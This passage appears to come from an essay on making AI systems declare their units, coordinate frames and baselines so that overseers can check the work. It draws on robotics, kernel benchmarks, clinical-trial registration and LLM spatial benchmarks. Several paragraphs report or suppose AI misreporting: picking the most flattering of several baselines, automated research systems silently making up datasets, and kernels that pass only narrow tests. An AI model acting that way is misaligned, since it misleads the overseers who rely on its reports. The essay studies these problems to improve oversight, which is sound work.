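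The shape looks like a circle on a map that gives a degree the same length in both directions. It also contains the well and forms a closed curve, so it will pass simple geometry checks. Checking its area on the ground would reveal the mistake, because it covers 1.57 km² instead of the 3.14 km² covered by a circle with a radius of 1 km. Measuring an east-west distance would also reveal it. A contract for map analysis could therefore prohibit distance calculations on coordinates in degrees. A test near the equator would not catch the mistake, because degrees of latitude and longitude are almost the same length there.

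#### Metric signature

In relativity, physicists combine the energies and momenta of two particles into a single number, called an inner product, whose sign depends on the metric signature, (+, −, −, −) or (−, +, +, +). Many formulas multiply these products in pairs, so the sign changes from switching signatures cancel.

For example, an electron and a positron (its antiparticle) can collide and produce two muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. The standard formula, which neglects the electron's mass, adds three terms. Two of them each multiply a pair of products, so they are the same in either convention. The third multiplies a single product by the square of the muon's mass, so its sign flips if someone puts products from one convention into a formula written for the other.

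For muons that leave at right angles to the beams, the correct sum is proportional to 1 + m²/E², where m is the muon's mass and E is the energy of each beam in matching units. The mistake changes this to 1 − m²/E². The result is only 0.02% too low when the beam energy is 100 times the muon's mass, but 40% too low when it is twice the mass. A check at high energy, where physicists often ignore masses to simplify the calculation, would therefore miss an error that a check at low energy would find. An even simpler check is to calculate the product of a particle's four-momentum with itself, which is m² in the first convention and −m² in the second.

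#### Factors of 2π in Fourier transforms

A Fourier transform describes a signal by the frequencies it contains, and an inverse transform recovers the signal. If the frequencies are in radians per second, the two steps together need a factor of 1/(2π). Some authors put all of it in the inverse transform, and others put 1/√(2π) in each step. Programmers commonly test such code by transforming a signal and then transforming it back, and code using either convention passes this test.

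The difference matters when someone combines a formula from one convention with code from the other. In the first convention, a program can blur a signal by multiplying its transform by the transform of the blur. In the second, the product needs an extra factor of √(2π), about 2.5. Without that factor, the blurred signal is 2.5 times too weak, but every peak has the right shape and position, so a graph scaled to its own maximum looks correct. If the blur only spreads the signal out, the signal's total should stay the same, so adding it up before and after would show that it had fallen to 40% of its original value.

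These examples suggest that a declaration is more useful when it includes a known point to test. A model can write "Swiss heights" at the top of a file without using them, but if it also gives a point whose Swiss height is known, the overseer can test the claim. Because the model could have copied that height from a reference document, the best test is to run the artifact's own code on the point and check that it gives the right height.

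### Frames as types in robot software

Robots have many frames because each part can have its own. A camera measures an obstacle's position relative to the camera, but controlling the wheels requires the position relative to the robot's body, and planning may require it relative to the room. In *PhysFrame*, Kate, Chinn and colleagues (2021) point to one commercial robot with 81 frames. Their tool checks programs that use ROS (Robot Operating System), a popular open-source framework for robot software.

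PhysFrame treats frames much as a units checker treats units. It gives each position a type that includes its frame's name, origin and axis directions. A program may add two positions only if they are in the same frame. A conversion's type includes its starting and ending frames, so a program may apply it only to data in the starting frame. The frames must also form a tree, in which each has at most one parent, because a loop could create two routes between the same pair of frames that give different answers.

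PhysFrame infers most frames from ROS functions, configuration files and the constant matrices in the code, so programmers don't have to add labels. It turns a matrix that rotates the axes by 90° into a simple rule, such as "the old x axis is now the z axis", and combines these rules by following each axis through them.

This method found a mistake in code that connected ROS to ORB-SLAM2, a program that builds maps from camera images. ROS axes point forward, left and up, while ORB-SLAM2's axes point right, down and forward. The code had to convert from ROS to ORB-SLAM2, apply the camera's position, and convert back, but the programmer had left out the last step. PhysFrame inferred that the result's axes pointed right, down and forward. The calculation was internally consistent, so the tool could detect the error only because ROS conventions require the axes of the camera and map frames to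 point forward, left and up.

Kate and colleagues ran PhysFrame on 180 ROS projects. It reported 190 inconsistencies in 100 of them, and manual examination confirmed 154, or 81%. The breakdown is more informative than the total:

- In 92 of the confirmed cases, programmers had published data without naming its frame. In another 8, they had left out the name of a second frame that the data type required.
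- In 29 cases, the name of a conversion gave its direction backward.
- In 12 cases, the tree of frames was faulty, for example because it contained a loop.
- Only 8 cases were incorrect conversions like the one in the ORB-SLAM2 code, and another 9 reports of this kind were false alarms.
- The other 5 were unnecessary conversions or sensors with an implausible position, exactly at the center of another part.

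Most of the confirmed cases were therefore missing declarations rather than wrong numbers. Kate and colleagues class missing frames as "technical debt", meaning a weakness that may cause trouble when someone maintains or reuses the code. For example, one satellite navigation package published the robot's position without specifying where on the robot the receiver was. Another package used that data as if the receiver were at the robot's origin, so the position was wrong whenever the receiver was somewhere else.

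The study supports the idea that stating the frame exposes real errors, but it doesn't show how many of those errors affect a robot's behavior. The team reported 52 cases to developers of recently active projects and received 18 replies. In 15 of these, the developers accepted or fixed the problem. In the other three they declined, in some cases because they did not expect anyone else to use the code. The study also gives no estimate of how many errors the tool missed. Like the studies of units, it covers only code that people wrote.

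A 90° turn in the code may mean that two parts name their axes differently, or that someone mounted a camera sideways. PhysFrame treats it as a naming difference, which is more common, and so raises a false alarm when the camera is sideways. Kate and colleagues expect that if future frameworks let developers declare the frame of each variable, a checker could find every inconsistency without false alarms. As with units, a developer who consistently declared the wrong frame could still pass the check.

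### A shared convention or a statement in each file

The forward, left and up rule comes from REP 103, Open Robotics' *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions*, which calls for SI units and right-handed axes in ROS software. On a map, x points east, y north and z up. The exceptions are camera frames, which developers mark with the suffix "_optical", and frames for outdoor systems that traditionally use north, east and down, which they mark with "_ned". Anyone who departs from the rules in other ways should justify and document the choice.

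REP 103 also discourages Euler angles, which describe an orientation as three successive turns, because there are 24 valid conventions for them. Three angles given without their convention could therefore be read in 24 ways.

In ROS, a robot's heading is zero when it faces east and increases counterclockwise, while a compass bearing is zero at north and increases clockwise. Subtracting either one from 90° gives the other. A developer who confused the two would soon notice if the robot faced north, where its bearing is 0° and its ROS heading is 90°. But a test drive to the northeast would not reveal the error, because both values are 45°.

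ROS combines this shared convention, REP 103, which sets the directions of the axes, with a frame_id field in each message, which names the frame the data belong to, according to the ROS documentation. In PhysFrame's 92 cases of missing frames, programmers had not filled in this kind of field. Stating the direction of a conversion is harder. ROS describes a conversion as going from the parent frame to the child frame, but programs use it to convert data from the child frame to the parent frame. Readers who take the description literally could convert in the wrong direction, as happened at Laufenburg.

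A shared convention supplies the required frame in advance, which is how PhysFrame could identify the ORB-SLAM2 mistake without knowing what the programmer intended. It also saves work, because ten programs with ten conventions need 90 one-way conversions to exchange data directly, but at most 20 if each converts to and from a common standard. The weakness of relying on a convention without a separate statement in each artifact is that an unlabeled file is ambiguous, as it is when a units attribute is missing.

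A statement in each artifact removes that ambiguity and works where no common convention exists, but it helps only if a person or program reads it. OpenUSD, a file format for three-dimensional scenes, lets files state how many meters one unit represents and which axis points up. NVIDIA's *Units in OpenUSD* warns that if someone places a 6-meter tree from a file in meters into a scene in centimeters, the tree will be 6 cm tall by default, because the software does not automatically convert units even when both files state them correctly. The ArduPilot bug described earlier had a similar cause, since the message specified its frame but the receiving code never read that field.

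Open Robotics' draft robotics standard, *OpenUSD Conventions for Simulation Asset Interoperability in Open Source Robotics*, would require every file to use meters, with z pointing up, and also to state that one unit equals 1.0 meters. Its editors opened it for comment in a forum post titled *Draft REP 158*. Although only one value is allowed, requiring files to state it lets a program reject a file that gives a different value, such as 0.01, or none.

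The draft also says that simulators are "entitled to assume 1.0 scaling", so a simulator may skip the field, and another program has to check it before the file reaches the simulator. Even with that check, if someone wrote 1.0 but left the shapes in millimeters, the file would pass and the 6-meter tree would be 6 kilometers tall.

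## Baselines, and what science learned from declaring methods in advance

The remaining part of a reference frame is the baseline, against which someone measures a difference or an improvement. Four kinds are common in technical work:

- A zero level. A tire gauge that reads 2.2 bar is measuring pressure above that of the surrounding air, so an engineer who needs the absolute pressure has to add about 1 bar.
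- A reference period. A town's electricity use in July may be 20% higher than in April and 3% lower than in the previous July.
- A control group. If 70% of patients recover with a drug and 65% recover without it, the drug's effect is 5 percentage points, not 70.
- A comparison method. A program, design or treatment is faster or better than some particular alternative.

### One result, several true descriptions

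Suppose a drug reduces the risk of a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Its makers can correctly say that it halved the risk, taking the original risk as the baseline, or that it lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, counting the change as a share of all patients. Among 10,000 patients who take it, 10 avoid a stroke, 10 have one anyway, and 9,980 would not have had one even without the drug. A drug that reduced the risk from 200 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000 would also halve it, but would prevent a hundred times as many strokes.

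Writing "down 0.1%" is worse than clearly stating either the absolute or the relative change, because readers cannot tell whether the risk fell from 0.2% to 0.1% or by a thousandth of itself, from 0.2% to 0.1998%. Giving both risks lets readers calculate either change.

The size of a speed-up also depends on the baseline. Suppose a program takes 80 seconds and an AI system rewrites it to take 8, a tenfold speed-up over the unoptimized code. If a standard compiler setting already brings the original down to 10 seconds, the rewrite is only 1.25 times faster than the original with that setting on.

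Dividing by eight reduces the claimed speedup, but if the system tries five rewrites, the same one is fastest against either baseline. Comparing the rewrites with each other therefore cannot reveal a weak baseline, just as measuring one side of the Laufenburg bridge could not reveal that it was at the wrong height.

A weak baseline can be harder to detect than a wrong unit, even when the baseline is declared. "Ten times faster than the unoptimized code" may be true of the baseline the author used, but an overseer can tell that it was a poor choice only by knowing what the baseline should have been. An interface specification often settles which unit is correct. Although a baseline can be stated in one line, assessing it can require an expert who knows which alternatives exist, how well each performs on this problem, and what a competent user would have done without the new method.

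### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Engineers describe the motion of fluids such as air and water with partial differential equations, which computers solve approximately. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning in this way and compared its speed with that of a standard method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard method. They judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

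They applied two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can trade accuracy for speed, for example by dividing space into a coarser grid. Many articles had compared a fairly inaccurate neural network with the highly accurate solver that generated its training data. Such a comparison could show a large speedup even for the same solver run on a coarser grid. The second rule is to compare against a method that is efficient for the particular equation, because a poorly chosen one can be orders of magnitude slower than the best.

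McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the stronger baseline beat the neural network. One network was 24 times faster than a standard method but 10 times slower than a better one. Another was a thousand times faster than a solver on a 64 × 64 grid but only seven times faster than one on a 7 × 7 grid, which is still a real improvement. They mostly picked highly cited articles on fairly simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

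The 79% figure rests on the judgment of two people working in their own specialty. They passed articles when they were unsure, and they marked eight as probably using an inefficient method. They write that even researchers with years of experience can find it quite difficult to predict which standard method will do best on a given equation.

Experts could judge the baselines only because the articles described them, but those descriptions were useful only once experts examined them. Three articles each gave a comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and one with a stronger baseline later, so a reader who stopped at the abstract would have seen only the more favorable figure. Articles with fair comparisons also tended to report smaller gains, so an unusually large improvement is a reason to check the baseline first.

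### Speed-ups from AI-written code

Language models now speed up code, including GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs a calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. KernelBench is a set of 250 problems in which models try to write kernels that run faster than PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the scores depend on one setting.

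Recent NVIDIA processors have special circuits for multiplying matrices, and a single line of PyTorch code lets ordinary 32-bit calculations use them. This setting, TF32, rounds the numbers slightly and can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times faster. The standard KernelBench baseline leaves it off. A model can write a kernel that does little more than call NVIDIA's own matrix library with the fast circuits enabled, and it will be scored as a large speed-up. Any PyTorch user could have had the same speed with that one line.

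OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the standard rules. With TF32 turned on in the baseline and stricter correctness tests, its average fell to 0.88, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. Part of the fall came from the stricter tests, which caught kernels that gave correct answers only for the kind of input in the standard test. On the middle difficulty level, where each problem chains several operations, the new baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests then lowered it only to 0.85.

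The right baseline depends on the user. Someone who needs full 32-bit precision cannot turn TF32 on, so the slower baseline would be fair. A kernel that used TF32 internally would then break the rule about equal accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice penalizes models for handing work to NVIDIA's library. They also tried a 16-bit number format, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, and GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on the middle level. The same model on the same level of problems can therefore be well ahead of PyTorch or behind it, depending on the baseline, and "compared with PyTorch" accurately describes the baseline in either case.

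Zhang and colleagues did not use PyTorch's compiler, partly because it fails on some programs. *KernelOPT* (2026), which describes a system that searches for faster kernels, reports average speed-ups from the compiler alone of 1.22, 1.56 and 1.43 on three levels of problems. If the compiler makes a program 1.56 times faster, an AI-written kernel that is 1.5 times faster than uncompiled PyTorch is slightly slower than the compiled version. Yet according to *Dr. Kernel* (2026), most earlier work compared AI-written kernels only with uncompiled PyTorch.

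The processor is part of the baseline too. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), 18% of correct kernels ran slower than PyTorch on one NVIDIA processor, and 76% did on another. Newer models may well write faster kernels, but their speed-ups will still depend on the baseline.

### Comparisons that nobody made

Sometimes the right baseline is missing. In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, and an elaborate system selects which ones to keep and build on. Developers of these systems typically haven't compared them with anything simpler. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared one of them, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple alternatives on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The simpler alternative samples many independent programs from the model and keeps the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve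 on four problems. The other gives the model some earlier programs that ran successfully, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each problem, so repeating the experiment could change these counts.

Gideoni and colleagues also found that the name of a method doesn't fully describe a baseline. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for one of the problems, packing circles of different sizes into a square, includes expert hints. The system reached its previously published result in three out of three runs with the hints and in one out of three without them. A comparison that gave the hints to one system but not its competitor would therefore have partly measured the effect of the hints.

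AI systems that carry out whole research projects also omit comparisons. In *ScientistOne* (2026), an automatic reviewer assessed papers from several such systems, and missing comparisons with published baselines were one of the two problems it reported most often. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that two systems sometimes made up their own datasets, or used only part of the data they received, without mentioning it in their papers. Readers can't detect these choices from the finished paper, so the study recommends that journals also require the logs and code.

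A harder problem arises when the author runs several comparisons but reports only some of them. A system could time its program against five baselines, report only the most flattering one and still describe it accurately. Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI systems did, and they addressed it by requiring people to declare their methods before they had any results.

### Trial registration and switched outcomes

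A clinical trial can measure many outcomes, such as blood pressure, heart attacks and days in hospital. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of appearing to change through luck. The chance that at least one appears to change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers who choose their outcome after seeing the data will usually have something to report, even if the drug does nothing. To prevent this, laws in many countries require them to list their outcomes in a public, dated register before the trial starts, and to say which are primary, meaning the ones they will mainly use to judge the treatment.

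In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether researchers reported the outcomes they had specified in advance. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015. For each trial, they found the outcomes listed in a protocol or registry entry from before the trial began, then looked for each one in the article and its appendices. A second researcher checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change, because there are often good reasons for one.

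They found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials, or 87%. Researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added 365 new outcomes without saying that these were new, which is more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues put their data online for anyone to dispute, and they learned of only two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they had recorded. (They also added two outcomes to their own study after planning it, and said so.)

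All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a guideline that requires authors to report their planned outcomes and explain any changes, but most of the trials they published broke it. The team took one to seven hours to check each trial, and wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

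Registration made switched outcomes detectable, but someone still had to look for them, and journals often did not correct the record afterwards. The study had no group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether registration makes switching less common. The team also didn't judge whether any particular switch changed a trial's conclusion.

### Reporting checklists

The ARRIVE checklist covers the details that an article on animal experiments should report, such as how the researchers assigned animals to groups. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested whether asking for the checklist makes articles more complete. Their trial, IICARus, randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. For 845 of them, the journal told authors to fill in the checklist and give the page on which they had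 dealt with each item. It handled the other 844 as usual. Two trained reviewers assessed each of the 672 manuscripts that the journal eventually accepted, without knowing its group.

No manuscript in either group met all 38 requirements. The median manuscript met 39.5% of the relevant ones in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other. The only statistically significant improvement was in the share of manuscripts that described the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, which rose from 52% to 74%. The median time in the journal's office was nine days for the checklist group and six for the other.

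The journal asked for a completed checklist, and 301 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in the checklist group had one. But nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts, although an editor could have checked an entry by turning to the page it named. Some items would have been hard to check anyway. Reviewers agreed closely on whether a title named the species, but they agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether the authors had specified their unit of analysis (single animals or whole litters, for example).

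Checklists can be reasonably defended. Meeting all 38 requirements is a strict test, and the share of manuscripts meeting a requirement was higher in the checklist group for 29 of the 38 and lower for only six. Most of these differences are tiny and they are not independent, so they are weak evidence, but a small real benefit would produce a similar pattern. The trial also tested only whether filling in a checklist improves the manuscript, not whether reading the checklist helps an editor find what is missing, which is closer to what the proposal for AI systems needs.

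Checklists have worked better where journals did more to enforce them. Ten *Nature* journals made a different checklist compulsory when authors first revised their manuscripts, and Hair and colleagues cite evidence that reporting then improved significantly compared with other journals. One study of that policy, *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), compared 223 articles from before the change with 225 from after it, alongside similar articles from other journals. This is weaker evidence than a trial because the journals were not randomly assigned. Hair and colleagues also cite earlier findings that assessing manuscripts against a guideline during peer review improves them. However, *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, which covered 421 manuscripts, found that asking the usual peer reviewers to check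 certain items made no difference.

### Numbers that have to agree

Psychologists have developed two checks that work on articles as normally written. Both are possible because some published numbers limit what others can be.

A psychology article might report "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". Here t is the size of an effect relative to the noise in the data, and 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the number of participants. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. For a given kind of test, t and the degrees of freedom determine p, so reporting p as well is redundant. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used this redundancy in a program called statcheck. It finds such results in an article's text, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the published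 one, allowing for rounding. In this example, a t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which contradicts the article. But a t of almost 2.05 also rounds to 2.0 and gives .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

The team ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It could read results in 16,695 of them, and about half of those articles had at least one p-value that did not match. In 13%, a mismatch changed whether a result counted as statistically significant.

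Statcheck can read so many articles because psychologists write their results in a fixed format, but it misses results in any other form. Nuijten and colleagues compared it with a manual check and found that it had read about two-thirds of the results. It missed most of those in tables, and those with an extra number in the middle. When the numbers in a result are inconsistent, it also can't identify which one is wrong.

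Researchers who run many tests should often adjust their p-values upward, but statcheck can flag a correctly adjusted value as an error. It will pass an article whose authors wrongly left out the adjustment. If authors declared the adjustment in a standard form, the program could account for it.

Some journals have since made statcheck part of peer review. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* compared more than 7,000 articles from two psychology journals that did this and two similar ones that did not, and linked the change to a steep fall in mismatched p-values. The journals chose to adopt statcheck, so other reforms they made may have contributed. Still, the result is very different from that of IICARus, probably in part because a program did the checking.

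*The GRIM Test* describes a check that needs even less information. Suppose 25 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. It can be 3.48 but not 3.47. With 25 people, only a quarter of all two-decimal means are possible, so the test would catch about three-quarters of random errors. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test catches nothing. The paper reports results for 260 recent articles. The test could be applied to 71 of them, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible mean.

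GRIM depends on an article stating how many people answered a question and that they answered in whole numbers. If the article instead gives the total number of participants, and three of them skipped the question, a correct mean may look impossible.

### When a declaration helps

These four cases differ in when people made their statements, how specific they were, what they could be compared with, and who compared them.

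| Case | Made before the result? | Specific? | What it overlapped with | Who compared them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Yes | Usually a named outcome | The outcomes in the article | Outside researchers, after publication |
| ARRIVE checklist | No, on submission | Only some items | The pages it cited | Nobody at the journal |
| statcheck | No | Yes, exact numbers | Other numbers in the same result | A program |
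| GRIM | No | Yes, exact numbers | The number of answers | Anyone who can do the division |

In every case that exposed errors, someone had made the comparison. Timing seems to matter only for some kinds of statement. Once t and the degrees of freedom are fixed, there is one correct p-value, no matter when the author writes it down. But there are several legitimate options for an outcome or a baseline, so an author can choose one after seeing the results and still keep every number consistent and every description true.

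The same distinction applies to AI systems. An overseer can check the label "newtons" on a table equally well whether the model wrote it first or last. But the model should name its baseline before it measures anything, in a record that it cannot change without leaving a trace. Trial registers work this way, and their dated versions let Goldacre and colleagues see what researchers had promised before each trial began.

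A baseline also needs to be stated so that it can be checked against other reported information. An overseer can check almost nothing in "Baseline: PyTorch". If the model has to report the old running time, the new one and the speed-up, any two of those numbers determine the third, so a program can test whether they agree, as statcheck does with p-values. This would catch a number that someone copied wrongly, but not a wrong running time that the model had used to calculate the speed-up, because the three numbers would still agree. Running the baseline again is a better test.

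For a GPU kernel, a specific baseline declaration would name the processor, the number format, the version of PyTorch, whether TF32 and the compiler are on, and how much numerical error the user will accept. A program could set up that baseline, time it and reject a claim that did not hold. But it could not check whether a competent user would have chosen those settings. Trial registration has the same limitation, since researchers can register an outcome that doesn't matter to patients and then report it faithfully.

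## How often AI systems leave the frame unstated or get it wrong

People made most of the errors described so far. Requiring declarations from AI systems is worthwhile only if language models make similar errors often enough to matter. Researchers have measured error rates on many tasks that depend on the frame, but these rates also include errors that a declaration couldn't expose.

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model has to write a program that simulates a table standing on the ground. The table's origin, the point that defines its position, is at the center of its top. If the legs are 70 cm long and the top is 4 cm thick, the origin should be 72 cm above the ground. Many models added only the length of the legs, which would put the origin at 70 cm and the feet 2 cm below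 the ground.

A mistake like this could have three causes:

- The task never fixed the frame. If nobody had said where the table's origin was, a model could reasonably have put it on the underside of the top, and 70 cm would be correct. Declaring that choice would let the user accept it or change it.
- The model chose the wrong frame. The description put the origin at the center of the top, but the model measured from the underside. If it declared "origin on the underside of the top", anyone who compared this with the description would see the error.
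- The model chose the right frame and miscalculated. It measured from the center but left out the last 2 cm. Its declaration would be correct, so reading it would expose nothing, although an overseer could use it to test the result, for example by calculating the height of the feet.

The program contains the same 70 cm in each case, so scoring only the result can't distinguish the cases. The description gave the origin here, so the models either chose the wrong frame or miscalculated.

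### Simulations that run but are wrong

The table was one of 84 kinds of task in the benchmark. Most of the tests used 50 simpler kinds, such as pendulums, cranks and basic vehicles made of rigid parts. The researchers tested 32 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2. Each model attempted each of the 50 simpler tasks 20 times with different numbers. The researchers compared its program with an expert's, checking the parts, connections, settings and simulated motion.

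On average, 9.9% of simulations from the eight best open-weight models, which came from the Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss families, failed to finish, which at least alerts the user. Another 17.1% ran normally but got the forces, masses or motion wrong. The comparable figure is 12.9% for GPT-5.2 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Only some of these errors are frame errors. The researchers sorted the wrong settings from five of the open-weight models by type. When the models answered without first reasoning step by step, about 30% of the errors concerned the position or orientation of a part, or of a point on it. Another 19% concerned mass and inertia, which a statement of coordinates would not expose. A further 19% concerned joints and springs, a category that includes both frame errors, such as an axis pointing the wrong way, and other errors, such as the wrong stiffness.

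Letting the models reason first cut position and orientation errors by about 72%, so they often had the information they needed and used it better with more working. But two of the five models solved fewer problems overall with reasoning switched on.

Gerstmayr and colleagues examined the tasks that the best commercial models had failed and found that some apparent errors came from mistakes in the researchers' own task descriptions and reference solutions. They estimate that, on the simpler tasks, the best model led them to find about as many human errors as it made.

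### Latitude, longitude and map grids

Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, asked models to read descriptions of places and give the latitudes and longitudes that enclosed them. Some answers had the wrong sign, such as 95.163 in place of −95.163. A minus sign in front of a longitude means west, so at Houston's latitude this error moves a place from Texas to Tibet.

In samples of 100 answers, Qwen3 14B got the sign of a coordinate wrong 15 times, Qwen2.5 72B three times, Llama 3.3 70B twice and Llama 3.1 405B never. When the researchers supplied the coordinates of places mentioned in the description, Qwen3 14B made the mistake only once. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the counts are mainly of historical interest. The researchers suggest that models learn the signs poorly because their training data mix two notations, "45° S" and "−45".

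The researchers made a similar mistake themselves. One of their prompts correctly defined latitude as a number between −90 and 90, but two examples a few lines later were wrong. One gave a park in Paris a longitude of 48.855 and a latitude of 2.296, which are swapped. The other gave South America a latitude of −109.712, which is outside the defined range. A range check would have caught the South America error but not the Paris one.

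*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models, without tools, on 17 tasks involving coordinates. In one task, models had to convert latitude and longitude to other systems, including Universal Transverse Mercator (UTM), which divides the world into 60 strips and gives positions in meters east and north. They averaged 39.3%, with scores from 3.8% for Qwen3 8B to 90.8% for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested.

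Most of the failures in this 61% look like bad arithmetic rather than frame errors. The UTM formulas are long, and an answer had to be within 10 meters to count. With Web Mercator, a simpler system that online maps use, models usually got the east-west coordinate right, because it needs only a multiplication. Most of their errors were in the north-south coordinate, which needs a tangent and a logarithm. Confusing two coordinate systems would not explain why models did better in one direction. A model could avoid these arithmetic errors by calling a standard mapping library.

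Even a single wrong answer can be hard to diagnose. UTM adds 10,000,000 meters to northward coordinates in the southern hemisphere to keep them positive. For a town in Kenya just south of the equator, the correct coordinate was 9,850,361, and GPT-4.1 answered 985,045. Truong and colleagues note the missing digit and conclude that the model had omitted the 10,000,000. But omitting it would have given −149,639. The answer looks more like 9,850,450 with a digit missing, so the model probably used the right frame and dropped a digit.

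Another of GPT-4.1's errors does involve the frame. It correctly converted the numbers for a point at 2.4° north and 43.0° east but labeled the first number east and the second north, which moves the point from Somalia to southern France. If the model had also stated that latitude came first, a program could have detected that the "east" label on the first number contradicted this.

The benchmark also contains a question that doesn't specify its frame. It asks whether the direction from a point in Kenya to a point in Portugal is north, south, east or west. The expected answer is west, which makes sense if one compares degrees of latitude and longitude, because the point in Portugal is 43° farther west and 40° farther north. But the shortest route starts out about 39° west of north, which is closer to north than to west. Models averaged 53.6% on questions of this type, and some of the answers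 marked wrong may have been right under a different definition of direction. If a model had stated its definition, the ambiguity would have been obvious.

### Left, right, front and back

Ordinary words for position are ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose a car is facing you and someone says that a ball is to the left of the car. The ball is on your left if the speaker is using the viewer's frame, but on your right if the speaker is using the object's frame, where "left" means the car's left. If the car is side-on to you, "in front of the car" is ambiguous too, and may mean between you and the car or near the headlights.

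A tree has no front of its own, so speakers have to use the viewer's position, but they can still disagree about which side is the front. English speakers usually say that a ball between them and a tree is in front of the tree, while Hausa speakers often say it is behind the tree, as if the tree faced the same way they do.

COMFORT, a 2024 test of nine models that accept images as well as text, examined these ambiguities. When a question left the frame open, the models partly followed English conventions, but their answers were inconsistent. They also tended to apply English conventions in other languages. They had trouble switching to a different frame when the question called for one. This is more serious for the proposal than the inconsistency, because a user who has specified the frame will expect the model to use it.

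*Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) tested whether models could follow a specified frame, using only text and coordinates. A walker at (0, 0) who faces up the grid might be told "right 2, forward 1". If the directions are fixed to the grid, the walker ends at (2, 1). If they turn with the walker, "forward" means toward the right of the grid after the first move, and the walker ends at (3, 0).

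In one version, models received a path as a list of coordinates and had to write the instructions. When the directions turned with the walker instead of staying fixed, Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy fell from 100% to 47% and GPT-4o's fell from 89% to 67%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% with both kinds of directions.

In their written reasoning, larger models often worked out the walker's new heading correctly but then used the fixed grid for the next step. GPT-4o did this mostly on longer paths. In one case the walker was facing left and had to turn right, so it should then have faced up the grid. The model concluded that it was now facing right, as if "right" were a fixed direction.

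If an answer switches frames partway through, a declaration at the top could be sincere and correct for the first few steps but wrong for the rest. An overseer would have to check the answer step by step.

Many models also reversed front and back. They described an object between the viewer and a reference object as behind the reference object, but under the English convention, which the test followed, it is in front. Sidhu and Hockenmaier scored these answers by how closely the position words matched the correct ones. GPT-4o scored 65.5 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Pro 93.

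Gemini's score fell to 62 on a harder task that combined several skills. It had to follow directions, pick out two structures from a list of blocks, and describe where one was relative to the other from its final position. Some of the errors were reversals of front and back, but others came from confusing similar shapes. By early 2026, then, the best models could handle a turning frame when that was the whole problem, but were less reliable when it was part of a larger task.

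### Instructions for computer-aided design

Engineers who use computer-aided design (CAD) software often begin with a sketch, a flat outline that the software extends into a solid. Sun and Sha (2026), in *LLM4CAD-Editor*, trained the open-weight model Qwen3 32B to edit scripts that describe such solids. In these scripts, a sketch has an origin and a normal, the direction at right angles to its plane. These fix the plane but not the direction of the sketch's x axis within it, which has to come from a convention. Anyone who reads the script under a different convention could rotate the outline by 90° without changing its shape.

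Instructions in plain English usually specify even less. Sun and Sha had another model, Qwen3-VL 32B, write instructions for each edit at up to three levels of detail. In one example, the edit replaces some rounded edges with beveled ones. These are the bottom edges in two of the instructions and the top edges of the base in the third. The most detailed instruction sets the bevel size to 0.05 but gives no unit.

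The researchers measured how well each edited part overlapped the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Instruction | What it specifies | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter level | Exact changes, usually with numbers | 0.935 |
| Operation level | The operation, such as adding a bevel | 0.871 |
| Functional level | The purpose, such as easier assembly | 0.708 |

The fall from 0.935 to 0.708 does not measure frame errors, because a request to make assembly easier has many good answers, and a part can match the intended one poorly and still do what the user wanted. Another model judged that 82% of the edits based on functional instructions satisfied them. But the study suggests that when users leave choices open, the model makes them and returns a finished part. Unless it also lists those choices, the user has to find them in the script.

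### Risk without treatment

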